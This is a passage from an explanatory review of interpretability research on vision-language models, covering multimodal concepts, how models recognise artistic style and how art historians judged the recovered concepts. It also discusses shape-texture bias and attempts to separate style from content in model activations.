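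If a unit had two descriptions, the researchers used CLIP and ALIGN, a comparable model, to measure how similar the descriptions were. They counted the unit as multimodal if both similarities were above 0.8. Otherwise they assigned it to whichever modality had the better-fitting description. This gave 2,291 textual concepts, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. The remaining 2,107 units, about 42%, got no concept.

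One multimodal unit responded to pictures of breakfast food and to words such as "eggs" and "bacon". Textual concepts can also be about pictures, as with a unit that responded to the words "black and white" in discussions of photographs and was described as "Black and white photography".

The number of multimodal concepts depends heavily on the threshold. Only 249 units had two descriptions to compare, and 223 of them count as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7 but only 23 at 0.9. The number also depends on the collection of examples used. Among the first 1,000 units, the researchers found 19 multimodal concepts with their main collection and 9 with one based on COCO. These results show that shared concepts exist in this SAE, but not how common they are.

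#### Better descriptions or fewer candidates

Lanza and colleagues also report better visual descriptions than those from an earlier method that used the same SAE. Their main change was to give the explainer the question and answer that accompanied each image. They used CLIP to compare each unit's images with all the descriptions. The unit's own description was the best match for 45% of the units, compared with 15% for the earlier method, and among the best five for 79%, compared with 31%.

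The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. The new method produced 602 visual and multimodal descriptions, while the earlier one produced 1,391 visual descriptions, so each of the new method's descriptions competed with fewer others. Units that are hard to describe may also have dropped out. When the researchers sorted the concepts into broad categories such as object, scene and colour and measured how well these fitted the images, the two methods were nearly equal.

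They also steered three units, one of each type, while the model told a story about a person. The multimodal concept seemed to change the story most, and the effects were generally stronger when the prompt included an image. But they set the activations to 60, nearly 20 times the average for a unit. Because they tested only one concept of each type, the difference between types could also come from the concepts they chose.

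## How concepts of artistic style were recovered and judged

Checking a concept of artistic style takes specialist knowledge, whereas anyone can check a dog concept against a photograph. Specialists also disagree about what a style is. Limpijankit and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and art historians, therefore ran the usual tests on models and also had six art historians judge the results. They wanted to know which visual concepts a model relies on when it names the style of an artwork, whether those concepts affect its answer, and whether they match what art historians look at.

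### What art historians mean by style

Meyer Schapiro's 1953 essay "Style" is one of the best-known attempts to define the term. Graduate students once had to read it, according to the journal caa.reviews. Schapiro defined style as what stays constant in the art of a person or group, mainly its forms but sometimes also its qualities and expression.

The philosopher Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, gave subject matter a larger role. He rejected the formula that subject is what an artist says and style is how the artist says it. If one historian writes about the battles of the Renaissance and another about its arts, the choice of topic is part of each writer's style. Likewise, Goya and El Greco characteristically differ in subject matter as well as in drawing and feeling.

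Goodman counts a feature as stylistic only if it helps to connect a work with a particular artist, period, region or school. The feature must also be part of what the work depicts, displays or expresses. This excludes museum labels, the chemistry of the pigments and signatures, even though they can reveal who made a painting.

On this account, a concept for saints or forests may well belong to a style, so researchers can't discard it as mere content. A concept for brown paint may indicate nothing by itself but still help identify a style when combined with others. Goodman also thought that people usually learn a style without being able to break it down into features, and that the test of their learning is how well they sort works. A model that sorts paintings well would pass this test, but nobody would know which features it had used.

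Many art historians now distrust the idea of style. Elsner (2003), in *Style*, quotes Schapiro's view that style is an essential object of study for art historians, then calls it "almost unthinkable" today. Style dominated the discipline for nearly all of the twentieth century but lost that position after the 1970s and 1980s. The first edition of the reference book that contains Elsner's essay, published in 1996, had no entry for "style". Critics object that definitions of style vary, that the term oversimplifies, and that earlier scholars used it to rank cultures, sometimes on racist assumptions. So even a model that named every style correctly would only match categories that many experts use with reservations.

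One way to analyze paintings despite these doubts is to start from features that art historians have already described. Ghildyal (2025), in *WP CLIP*, trained CLIP to score paintings on the five principles of Heinrich Wölfflin, an early twentieth-century art historian. One principle is whether a painting relies on clear outlines or on merging areas of light and colour. The scores are easy to interpret, but they can't reveal a feature that Wölfflin didn't list.

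Limpijankit and colleagues started from the model's activations, then asked experts what the concepts meant. This approach can reveal unexpected features, but the model may also group artworks in ways that mean little to an art historian. In *Artistic Style and the Play of Neural Style Representations*, Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues compared neural networks' representations of style with established definitions and found that they often differed.

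### How accurately models name styles

A model may identify a style correctly without using the features an art historian would, and early tests give some reason to suspect this. In *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?*, Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) tested four models not trained specifically for the task. They used about 24,400 paintings in 27 styles from WikiArt, a large online collection, and 1,576 oil paintings from 11 periods from the JenAesthetics dataset. They also had art historians select 147 paintings, mostly famous works that are hard to classify, for a third test set, ArTest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

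| Model | WikiArt | JenAesthetics | ArTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA | 30.4 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | 19.8 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 |

All four did much better than guessing, but a classifier that other researchers had trained for the task got 71.2% on WikiArt. GPT-4o did best on ArTest, although the art historians had chosen difficult works. It may have recognized many of the paintings, since its answers often included the artist and title. CLIP named the right artist for 63% of the works in ArTest but only 26% of those in WikiArt, which also suggests that famous works are easier for the models to recognize.

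Knowing the artist can help a model name the style. When Strafforello and colleagues told LLaVA who had painted each work in JenAesthetics and when, its accuracy rose from 38.8% to 59.3%. The same information didn't help on WikiArt, perhaps because many of its painters are less well known. A model that identifies a painting as a Monet and recalls that Monet was an Impressionist has named the style correctly, but it has inferred the style from the painter's name.

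In many of the errors, the models confused related styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. Other errors made no sense, as when CLIP classified the *Mona Lisa* as Minimalism. Strafforello and colleagues concluded that non-experts shouldn't rely on these models without supervision by art historians. They also considered allowing only one correct label per painting too strict, because art historians often disagree about a painting's style and one work can belong to several.

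Limpijankit and colleagues gave newer models the easier task of choosing among five styles. They grouped styles that look similar or belong to the same broad category. Each dataset has the same number of images for each style.

| Dataset | Styles | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Early modern art | Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo, Romanticism | 2,500 |
| Modern art | Abstract Expressionism, Color Field, Cubism, Fauvism, Minimalism | 2,500 |
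| Architecture | Art Nouveau, Baroque, Byzantine, Gothic, Romanesque | 1,500 |

The art came from WikiArt and the buildings from an existing architecture dataset. The researchers also tested the models on a control set of five WikiArt styles that are easy to tell apart. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Model | Early modern art | Modern art | Architecture | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
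| GPT5 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Molmo2 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The high scores on the control set suggest that the models have more trouble with fine distinctions than with artworks in general. Qwen3 recognized 91% of the Northern Renaissance works but only 58% of the Realist works and 51% of the Rococo works.

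LLaVA-1.5's scores for single styles are misleading. It recognized 82% of Romantic works and 80% of Baroque works, but only 5% of Realist works, because it gave one of two answers for almost everything. Similarly, it recognized 99% of Abstract Expressionist works but got only 29% of all the modern works right. The researchers chose to study Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5 more closely because both are open models and one is much more accurate than the other. The art historians studied concepts from Qwen3 and the early modern works.

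### Why whole images explained too little

Parekh and colleagues found concepts for words like "dog" by comparing whole photographs. When Limpijankit and colleagues did the same for artworks, the top-activating images usually showed what the works had in common but not why the model had chosen a style. For an engraving that Qwen3 classified as Northern Renaissance, the top images were other strange, crowded scenes, a motif that a person can recognize at once. But such pictures may share monsters, tormented figures and a particular way of drawing, and the top images don't show which of these led to the classification.

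A style label applies to the entire work, and the evidence for it may be spread across figures, brushwork, colour and light. Photographs of dogs are easier because the word "dog" refers to one thing in the picture.

The researchers therefore cut every work into a four-by-four grid and had the model name the style of each of the 16 crops. This produced 40,000 inputs from the 2,500 artworks and 24,000 from the 1,500 buildings. A crop might contain only a face, a cloud or a piece of ground, so a group of similar crops has fewer things in common than a group of similar paintings.

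For the engraving, the crops led to three concepts: black-and-white engraving with dense crosshatching, distressed figures entangled with monsters, and surreal landscapes with hybrid creatures or oversized forms. The first concept describes how the artist made the picture, while the other two describe what it shows.

But a crop leaves out the rest of the picture, which can matter a great deal for style. The art historians pointed out that Realism and Romanticism differ largely in what they represent, so it can be very hard to tell which one a painting belongs to without seeing its overall subject. The model also has to assign a style to every crop, even one that shows only sky. Its answer there may be little more than a guess, but the analysis still includes the activations behind it.

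#### From crops to 128 concepts

The researchers then used Semi-NMF to split the crops' activations into concepts. Unlike Parekh and colleagues, they also included inputs the model got wrong, so their concepts can help explain mistakes.

For the main analysis, they used layer 30 of Qwen3, a late layer, and 128 concepts. They tried between 8 and 512 concepts and chose 128 partly because people could still inspect that many by hand. Using more concepts reduced the reconstruction error, from 5.4% with 128 to 4.1% with 256 and 3.2% with 512.

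After semi-NMF, the average crop had 28.65 concepts with nonzero activations, most of them very weak. The researchers therefore counted a concept as active only if its activation was above the 90th percentile of all nonzero activations, about 10.3. This reduced the average to 2.9 concepts per crop, because the cut-off keeps a tenth of the nonzero activations. The lower average reflects the researchers' expectation that a small crop should contain only a few concepts, and isn't a discovery about the model. A cut-off at the 80th percentile would have given 5.7 concepts, and one at the 95th, 1.4.

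Each concept's 24 top crops come from different artworks, so one painting with a large blue sky cannot fill the set with nearly identical crops.

### Linking crop concepts to whole artworks

The crop concepts describe the model's answers about crops, but the researchers wanted to explain its answers about whole artworks. They couldn't look for the crop concepts directly in the whole image's vector, because a crowded painting produces a very different vector from a visually simple crop.

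Instead, they ran Semi-NMF a second time, on whole images, and learned 32 concepts that represent general motifs. They then used counts to find which crop concepts tend to occur in the images that activate each motif. The idea comes from text analysis, which can describe a topic by the words that are unusually common in documents about it. Here the motif corresponds to the topic, and the crop concepts correspond to the words.

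The measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a motif f and a crop concept c, it is

PMI(f, c) = log [P(c | f) / P(c)]

where P(c | f) is the share of images with motif f in which c is active in at least one crop, and P(c) is the same share among all images. Suppose a crop concept is present in 60% of the images with a given motif and 15% of all images. It is four times as common as usual, so its PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A concept that is equally common with and without the motif has a PMI of 0, however often it occurs. This keeps very common concepts, such as dark backgrounds, from appearing in every explanation.

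To explain the model's answer for a new artwork, the researchers find its strongest motif and list the crop concepts with the highest PMI for that motif. They did this, for example, for a Marcus Larson painting of a ship on a stormy sea.

However, this method can list concepts that aren't in the picture. When the researchers applied it to *The Temptation of St. Anthony* by David Teniers II, they noted that the third crop concept listed wasn't reflected in the painting. One reason is that PMI favours rare concepts. Suppose another crop concept appears in 8% of the images with a motif and 1% of all images. Its PMI is log 8, or about 2.08, so it ranks above the concept from the earlier example, even though 92% of the images with the motif don't contain it.

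Another reason is that every artwork with the same strongest motif gets the same list. With 32 motifs, there can be at most 32 different explanations for the whole dataset. A simple improvement would be to cut the new artwork into crops as well and drop any listed concept that isn't active in at least one of them.

#### Keeping the painting whole

Walton and Harth (2026), in *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, later located concepts within paintings without cutting the paintings up. They split vectors for whole paintings into 1,000 concepts using K-SVD, a dictionary learning method, and allowed only nonnegative activations. They then measured the same concepts in each image token, which gave a heatmap for every concept.

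One of the recovered concepts represents low horizons and billowing clouds. The four paintings that activate it most strongly are by Richard Wilson, an eighteenth-century Welsh painter, and Aelbert Cuyp, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. The heatmaps are weaker on figures, buildings and trees than on the surrounding landscape, which supports this description. Wilson collected Cuyp's work, so the similarity may reflect Cuyp's influence.

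Walton and Harth named each concept using curators' texts about the paintings that activated it most. A small language model scored passages for relevance, rating those about line, light, texture and composition above those about ownership or dates. GPT-5.1 then wrote the name and a description, keeping a claim only if the texts for several paintings supported it. The names are therefore based on expert writing, though a curator may have been describing something other than what activates the concept.

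Walton and Harth's concepts also come from a different kind of model. They trained their image encoder to reproduce a combination of each picture with its date, culture and written description. For the cloud concept, the part of the direction corresponding to written descriptions was the strongest. The method is therefore promising for describing paintings in art-historical terms, but it can't show what a general model such as Qwen3 uses when it names a style.

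### Do the concepts influence the model's answer?

Limpijankit and colleagues tested in three ways whether their crop concepts are related to the styles the model names. They predicted the model's answers from the concepts, blurred parts of the artworks, and removed concepts from the model's activations.

#### Predicting the answer

A linear probe is a classifier that gives each concept a weight for each style. To predict the model's answer, it multiplies every concept's activation by its weight, adds the results for each style, and chooses the style with the highest total. Suppose a crop has an activation of 12 for drapery and 5 for forests. If the weights for Baroque are 0.3 and −0.2, its total is 3.6 − 1.0 = 2.6. If the weights for Romanticism are −0.1 and 0.4, its total is −1.2 + 2.0 = 0.8. The probe therefore predicts that the model will answer "Baroque".

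For the early modern works, the probe predicted the model's answer for a crop from final-layer concepts with an accuracy of up to 0.95. Accuracy was still 0.85 when the probe's input included only which concepts were above the cut-off, without their strengths.

The score of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers record the model's vector when it is about to write the name of a style, so a late layer should contain the answer in some form. Even with only eight concepts, far too few to describe five styles in detail, a probe reached 0.89 at layer 30. Recording only whether each concept is on or off makes the test harder. Scores on this version rose from 0.59 with eight concepts to 0.70 with 16, 0.74 with 32 and 0.78 with 64. This is better evidence for using a large dictionary, because it shows that knowing which few concepts are present becomes more informative as the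 concepts become more specific.

LLaVA-1.5 nearly always answered with one of two styles, which made its answers easy to predict. Concepts from its early layers were enough to predict them, but that doesn't mean the model recognizes styles early.

The researchers also measured how many styles the crops for a typical concept come from, using the effective number of styles. This number is 1 if all the crops that activate a concept have the same style and 5 if they are spread evenly over all five. An even split between two styles gives 2, and a 90% to 10% split gives about 1.4. They calculated the number once with WikiArt's labels and once with the styles the model had named. These are the averages for Qwen3 with 128 concepts.

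| Layer | Styles according to WikiArt | Styles according to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.47 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.12 |
| 30 | 3.48 | 2.39 |

From layer 5 to layer 30, the concepts became much more closely tied to the style Qwen3 would name, but no more closely tied to WikiArt's style label. This is partly because Qwen3's answer forms in the later layers. It also shows that a concept can be specific to a style as Qwen3 classifies it without being specific to that style in art history. For example, some late concepts occurred mostly in crops that Qwen3 labeled Romanticism but WikiArt labels Realism.

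#### Blurring parts of the artwork

The probe shows only that concepts correlate with answers. To test whether the relevant parts of an artwork affect the answer, the researchers used works that the model had classified correctly. In each one, they blurred the four crops most closely linked to the style, according to the probe's weights, and gave the model the whole altered image. In one Romantic painting, the blurred crops showed a ship, blue water and birds.

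They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct style. If blurring lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the change is log 0.4 − log 0.8, or about −0.69. For comparison, they blurred four randomly chosen crops, and then four random crops that excluded the style-linked ones. They repeated each random version ten times and averaged the results.

Excluding the style-linked crops matters because a random four of the 16 crops include one of them on average. If those crops are important, blurring them should do the most damage, blurring four at random less, and blurring four of the others the least. The results followed this order in every setting, and the difference between the effects of blurring style-linked and random crops was statistically significant in almost all cases.

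The blurring test is the most convincing of the three, since it changes the picture itself and measures the answer for the whole work. It shows that the probe can find the parts of an artwork that matter. But blurring a ship removes much more detail than blurring a smooth sky, so the style-linked crops might have mattered partly because they were the most detailed. A comparison with equally detailed crops would settle this. Blurring also removes everything in a crop at once, so the test can't show whether the model needed the ship, the brushwork or the colour of the water.

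#### Subtracting a concept

To test a concept more directly, the researchers subtracted it from the model's activations while the model processed a single crop. They tested the three most active concepts in crops that they hadn't used for training and that the model had classified correctly. They measured how much each style's log-probability changed and compared this with the effect of subtracting ten random directions of the same length.

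If the probe has identified the right concepts, subtracting one with a large positive weight for Baroque should make "Baroque" less likely. Across all concept-style pairs, the Spearman correlation between the probe's weight and the effect of subtraction was −0.714. This measure compares rankings and would be −1 if a higher weight always meant a larger drop. So the probe's weights predict the effect of removing a concept fairly well, with plenty of exceptions.

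In the first version of the paper, for example, Concept 9, which represents human figures, drapery and strong contrasts of light and dark, was closely linked to Baroque in Qwen3. In that version, the researchers removed increasing amounts of each concept and recorded each style's raw score before the model turned it into a probability. On average, removing a concept lowered the score of 1.14 styles and raised the others, which suggests that most concepts support one style in particular. The correlation with the probe's weights ranged from −0.50 to −0.83 across styles.

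These results show that the directions influence the answer, but not that each one represents the visual theme of its top crops. A late direction could mostly represent that the model is about to write "Baroque", and its top crops would then show whatever Qwen3 associates most with Baroque. Subtracting it would make that answer less likely even if the model had no separate concept for drapery. The blurring test avoids this problem because it doesn't edit the model's activations, but it can't isolate a single concept, so the two tests are more useful together.

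### How art historians judged the concepts

The three art historians who labelled each concept also rated how well its 24 top crops belonged together, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very well"). These ratings measure whether a concept makes sense to an art historian, not whether the model uses it. One group of three rated half of the concepts, and another group rated the other half. The researchers used the majority score for each concept.

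Of the 128 concepts, 93 (73%) scored at least 3. The paper describes these as coherent art-historical concepts, but a 3 on the form meant "moderately (some shared elements)", which is a fairly lenient threshold. Historians' ratings of 24 randomly chosen crops would be a helpful comparison, since paintings from five related styles probably share some elements anyway.

Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even careful raters can disagree. If a concept's crops all have soft light but show very different things, one historian may notice the light immediately and another may see an unrelated collection of images. With moderate agreement and three raters per concept, another group of historians could easily reach the opposite verdict on some concepts.

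#### Content, form and style

A coherent concept isn't necessarily a concept of style, so the art historians also considered whether content, form or a historical style connects each concept's images. They used "content" for what a work represents, means or otherwise communicates, and "form" for qualities such as contour, scale, colour, tone and texture. They used "style" for historical categories that involve both, which is close to Goodman's view, and acknowledged that all three definitions are contested.

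Relatively few concepts grouped images mainly by historical style. One was concept 111, whose top crops all come from Rococo works, but most of them also show women, so the concept is partly about content. In the vast majority of concepts, the images were connected mainly by form, as in concept 33, or by content, as in concept 95. Most concepts combined content, form and style to some degree. For a few, such as concept 34, the historians couldn't tell what connected the images.

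This makes sense if a model recognizes styles by combining features. A concept for drapery doesn't have to be specific to the Baroque if the combination of drapery, dark backgrounds and strong light from one side usually is. Goodman made the same point about features that indicate nothing on their own. But it also means that the study mostly recovered features that make up styles, rather than a separate direction for each style, such as Baroque or Rococo.

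#### Relevance to a particular artwork

In another study, the art historians judged whether the concepts were relevant to particular works. Each historian first saw an artwork alone and chose its style, and could not change the answer later. The historian then saw three concepts, some linked to the work by the researchers' method and some chosen at random. For each concept, the historian answered whether it was reflected in the work and how relevant it was to the chosen style. The historian then learned which style the model had predicted and answered the same questions for that style. The model's prediction came last because someone who already knows that it was "Realism" may start to find reasons for it.

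The historians judged 53 of the 75 linked concepts (71%) relevant to the style prediction and the other 22 irrelevant. The paper's conclusion gives this figure as 73%, but that is the share of concepts that scored at least 3 for coherence in the other study. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty of about ten percentage points from having only 75 concepts.

The first version of the paper reported a much better result. It used 50 artworks, ten from each style, and the model had classified seven of each ten correctly. Five art historians judged 80 linked concepts and found 10% or 15% irrelevant, depending on whether the question was about the model's answer or their own. They thought 5 of the 80 (6%) weren't reflected in the artwork at all, compared with 72% of the random concepts.

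How the concepts were selected probably explains much of the difference. In the first version, the linked concepts were among those most strongly active in the artwork. The revised version evaluates the link through motifs and PMI, which can select a concept that the artwork doesn't contain. If this explanation is right, the lower figure reflects the link between crops and whole images more than the concepts themselves.

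The comparison with random concepts is also easier than it could be. In the first version, the researchers chose random concepts that weren't active in the artwork, so a historian could reject a concept for stormy seas because the painting showed a living room. The result confirms that the method can tell which concepts are present, but not that they are relevant to the style. A harder comparison would use concepts that are active in the artwork but that the probe doesn't link to the predicted style. If historians still preferred the linked concepts, that would be much stronger evidence that historians and the model use similar features.

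All the art historians belonged to the research team. They knew what the study was for and may have been more willing than outsiders to find a theme in a difficult set of crops. Hiding the model's answer and mixing in random concepts reduce this problem in the relevance study, but neither does so for the coherence ratings. Both studies are worth repeating with outside historians, especially since the moderate agreement suggests that the ratings depend on who gives them.

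#### Disputed labels

Some disagreements between Qwen3 and the WikiArt labels may be due to the labels. The art historians found that WikiArt's classifications often differ from the consensus in their field. Realism and Romanticism caused the most confusion, partly because the two overlap historically and partly because of how WikiArt assigns works to them. The errors behind the accuracy of 0.58 for Realism therefore include both real mistakes and cases in which an expert might agree with Qwen3.

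Two of the art historians looked more closely at cases where they and the model disagreed. They attributed some disagreements to concepts that group very different images together and others to a tendency to treat certain subjects as signs of one style.

Disputed WikiArt labels make the accuracy figures less reliable. They also affect the blurring test, which used only works where the model's answer matched the label. They matter much less for the probe, which predicts the model's answers whether or not they match the labels, and for the relevance ratings, where the historians compared concepts with their own choice of style and with the model's.

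## How object concepts and style concepts differ

No published study seems to have used top-activating images to name both object and style concepts in one model and then tested those names. CoX-LMM found its dog and bus concepts in DePALM's activations for whole photographs, while Limpijankit and colleagues analyzed Qwen3's activations for crops of artworks. A difference between their results could come from the model, the images or the method as easily as from the kind of concept. Studies that vary content and style within one set of images give more direct evidence, though most of them use artificial styles.

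### How much of the picture matters

A dog usually occupies one region of a photograph, while brushwork or a brown tint can extend over a whole painting. The maximum activation over the image tokens therefore suits many object concepts, and the mean suits many style concepts. Style names such as "soft light" are also harder to check than object names, because no single region matches them.

Crops could help measure how much of a picture a concept covers. A dog concept might be active in two of a picture's 16 crops, and a concept for a brown tint in all 16. But when Limpijankit and colleagues link crop concepts to whole artworks, they record only whether a concept is active in at least one crop, so a little crosshatching in one corner counts as much as crosshatching over the entire print. Counting the active crops instead would be an easy improvement.

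Some aspects of style, such as composition, don't appear in any single crop because they depend on how the parts of a painting relate to each other. Texture and colour recur across a painting, so a small crop can show them.

The choice between whole images and crops also seems to affect which kind of concept the method finds. One art historian sorted the concepts by theme, using the labels the six historians wrote. Historical style was the largest group among the 32 concepts from whole images, whereas most of the 128 concepts from crops were mainly about form or content. But the dictionaries also differ in size, and 32 concepts must be broader than 128 to cover the same artworks. Learning 32 concepts from crops would show how much of the difference comes from cropping.

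### Concepts that join content and form

The top crops for one of Qwen3's concepts were mainly black-and-white prints by Gustave Doré, made in the nineteenth century to illustrate Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Limpijankit and colleagues found this concept among those linked to *The Garland* (1873), a painting by Dante Gabriel Rossetti that Qwen3 correctly classified as Romanticism. The art historians couldn't immediately see why the concept was relevant, since the painting differs from the prints in colour, medium and subject. They could make sense of it only when they considered it with the painting's other concepts, which together clearly indicated Romanticism.

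The same concept came up for *The Triumph of Death* by Pieter Bruegel the Elder, a Northern Renaissance painting that Qwen3 misclassified as Baroque. Limpijankit and colleagues call this concept multiplicity. They think that the concept's images have several things in common, and that the model uses different ones for different artworks. For Bruegel, it might use the suffering figures, while for Rossetti it might use the prints' association with Romanticism.

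Concept multiplicity differs from polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron may respond to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, but no image needs to contain both. In a concept with multiplicity, all the crops combine the same elements of form and content. DUNE can sort a polysemantic neuron's images into cats and cars, but it probably couldn't split the Doré concept, because each crop contains both the printed lines and the scene from Dante.

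This distinction describes the top crops well, but the claim about how the model uses the concepts is less certain. A concept has only one activation for each input, so information about which thread matters for a particular painting would have to come from other concepts. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute this to "compositional neural circuitry" but did not trace it.

A simpler explanation is that the Doré concept may not be present in *The Garland* at all, because the link through motifs can select concepts that an artwork doesn't contain. A first check would be whether the concept is active in any crop of the artwork. Edited images could then test whether the concept requires a combination. If it does, colouring a Doré print should lower the concept's activation, and so should replacing the scene while keeping the black-and-white lines.

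### Subjects as signs of a style

The art historians also found that Qwen3 relied too much on content. For example, it associated a concept for trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than they did. Nature is important in much Romantic art, but the historians didn't make the connection when they saw the concept by itself. Limpijankit and colleagues call this content bias and suggest it may have causes similar to those of object bias, a known problem in vision-language models.

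Whether Qwen3 is wrong to associate forests with Romanticism depends partly on what counts as style. On Goodman's account, subject matter can be part of style. A crop of a forest gives the model little other evidence of style, so "Romanticism" is a reasonable guess if forests are most common in WikiArt's Romantic works. Comparing the strength of this association to the frequency of forests in each style would show whether Qwen3 exaggerates a real pattern. It would be more worrying if Qwen3 answered "Romanticism" for a forest even when everything else in the painting pointed to Realism.

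Models also make the opposite error, treating a style as a sign of a particular object. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on different mixtures of photographs, paintings, clipart and other kinds of picture. They then tested the models on sketches of objects that the models in the first four rows of the table had never seen as sketches.

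| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other kinds of picture, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Sketches of other possible answers made the models slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut, assuming that any sketch must show an object they had already seen sketched. The result in the fourth row supports this, because in that case the shortcut couldn't cause a wrong answer in the test.

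CLIP has to learn from varied pictures that a sketched dog and a photographed dog belong together, so an object concept is not automatically independent of style. In the models that learned this well, different kinds of picture shared more features in the middle layers.

### What happens across layers

The balance between content and style also seems to change as information moves through a vision-language model. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models*, a 2025 workshop study, traced both through a large model using methods adapted from neuroscience. The vision encoder strongly preserved style information while becoming increasingly selective for content. The language part of the model then strengthened content at the expense of style. Prompts could shift the balance modestly, but content still dominated in the deeper layers.

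If this holds for other models, the image encoder may be a better place to look for style concepts than the late layers of the language model. Limpijankit and colleagues used a late layer of Qwen3, where content may already have had an advantage over style, and this could have contributed to the content bias. But they recorded activations while Qwen3 answered a question about style, which may have preserved more style information than a general question would.

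### Shape and texture

Older research on object recognition provides similar evidence. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a model answers "cat" for 45 such images, "elephant" for 30 and something else for 25, its shape bias is 45/75, or 60%.

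People have a shape bias of 96%, while ResNet-50, an image classifier, has one of only 22%. CLIP's is about 60%. Vision-language models that answer in text ranged from 53% to 74% on multiple-choice questions, and most were above CLIP. (They included LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4V, so the figures may not describe current models.)

The image encoders passed on information about both shape and texture, but the language models used it very selectively. In the three models the researchers examined for this, nearly all the confidence went to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. This fits the workshop study's finding that the encoder preserves information that has less influence later.

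#### How far prompts shift the balance

The researchers also had a language model search for prompts that would change the shape bias. These prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Models were generally easier to shift towards texture than towards shape. People are only partly flexible too, since their shape bias falls only to about 70% when they are asked to identify the texture.

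Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts. Prompts worked almost perfectly for some of these conflicts. For example, when a word over a picture named a different object, a prompt could make the models choose the word in over 98% of cases.

An image's amplitude spectrum describes how much coarse and fine detail it has in each direction, while its phase determines where that detail is. When the researchers combined the amplitude of one image with the phase of another, the prompt had almost no effect on which image's object the models identified. The four models reported in detail identified the object from the amplitude image in at most 0.6% of cases with a neutral prompt, and in at most 3.5% with a prompt that targeted amplitude.

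Several of the cues that prompting didn't help with were hard to decode from the image tokens, even with a classifier trained to find them. A prompt can't restore information that the encoder has lost. Asking a model to pay attention to brushwork may fail for the same reason, although this study didn't test brushwork.

#### Why texture isn't the same as artistic style

Shape bias can look like evidence about style because researchers make the images with conflicting shapes and textures using style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) introduced a well-known version, which represents style by the correlations between different types of neurons in an image classifier. If one type responds to blue and another to wavy lines, a high correlation means that blue areas tend to be wavy. The method computes these correlations over the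 whole picture, so they don't record where the wavy blue areas are.

This measure captures a painting's colours and the texture of its brushwork, but not its composition or subject. It would therefore show a large difference between Doré's black-and-white prints and Rossetti's colour painting, even though both count as Romantic.

Texture also has a different role in the shape bias test, where it indicates which object is present. Elephant skin is part of what an elephant looks like, so a model that answers "elephant" has responded to content. CLIP's shape bias of 60% is therefore very weak evidence about whether it can recognize Baroque paintings.

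### Separating style from content

Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) point out in *The Cow of Rembrandt* that computer vision has traditionally assumed content and style are orthogonal. Several methods try to separate the two in CLIP's vectors. For example, *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* uses the fact that different parts of speech tend to describe different kinds of visual variation.

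In *AIComposer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a linear operation can easily separate style from content in CLIP's image vectors. They applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, to 20 styles from WikiArt and, separately, to 20 kinds of object from a collection of photographs. In both cases, the images formed fairly distinct clusters along the first two directions, although some styles formed several clusters.

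This result is weak evidence for the claim. The styles and objects came from different images, so it doesn't show that a style keeps the same direction when the object changes. Portraits and abstract paintings could form separate clusters because of what they show rather than their style. The analysis can also produce clear clusters by chance when there are few images and the vectors have many dimensions. Li and colleagues themselves used a small nonlinear network to combine content and style in their image-editing system.

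#### The same objects in every style

A better test shows each object in every style, so that style can't be inferred from content. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied 100 painting styles to each of 100 photographs to make 10,000 test images. They then transformed a vision model's activations to put content in one group of coordinates and style in another. They had learned the transformation from pairs of other images that shared either content or style.

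They compared three kinds of transformation. The first only reorders the neurons, so it works if some neurons represent content and others represent style. The second rotates the activation space, which works if content and style occupy directions at right angles to each other. The third can be any invertible linear map that keeps distortion of the space within a limit.

Suppose content lies along (1, 0) and style along (0.6, 0.8), the two directions from the Semi-NMF example. Because these directions aren't perpendicular, no rotation can separate content and style into different coordinates. A linear map that isn't limited to rotation can separate them, as the sparse autoencoder's encoder did for the same directions.

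For each image, the researchers found the 99 nearest neighbours in the style coordinates and the 99 nearest in the content coordinates. The style ratio below compares how often neighbours in each set shared the image's style, and the content ratio compares how often they shared its content. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
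| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

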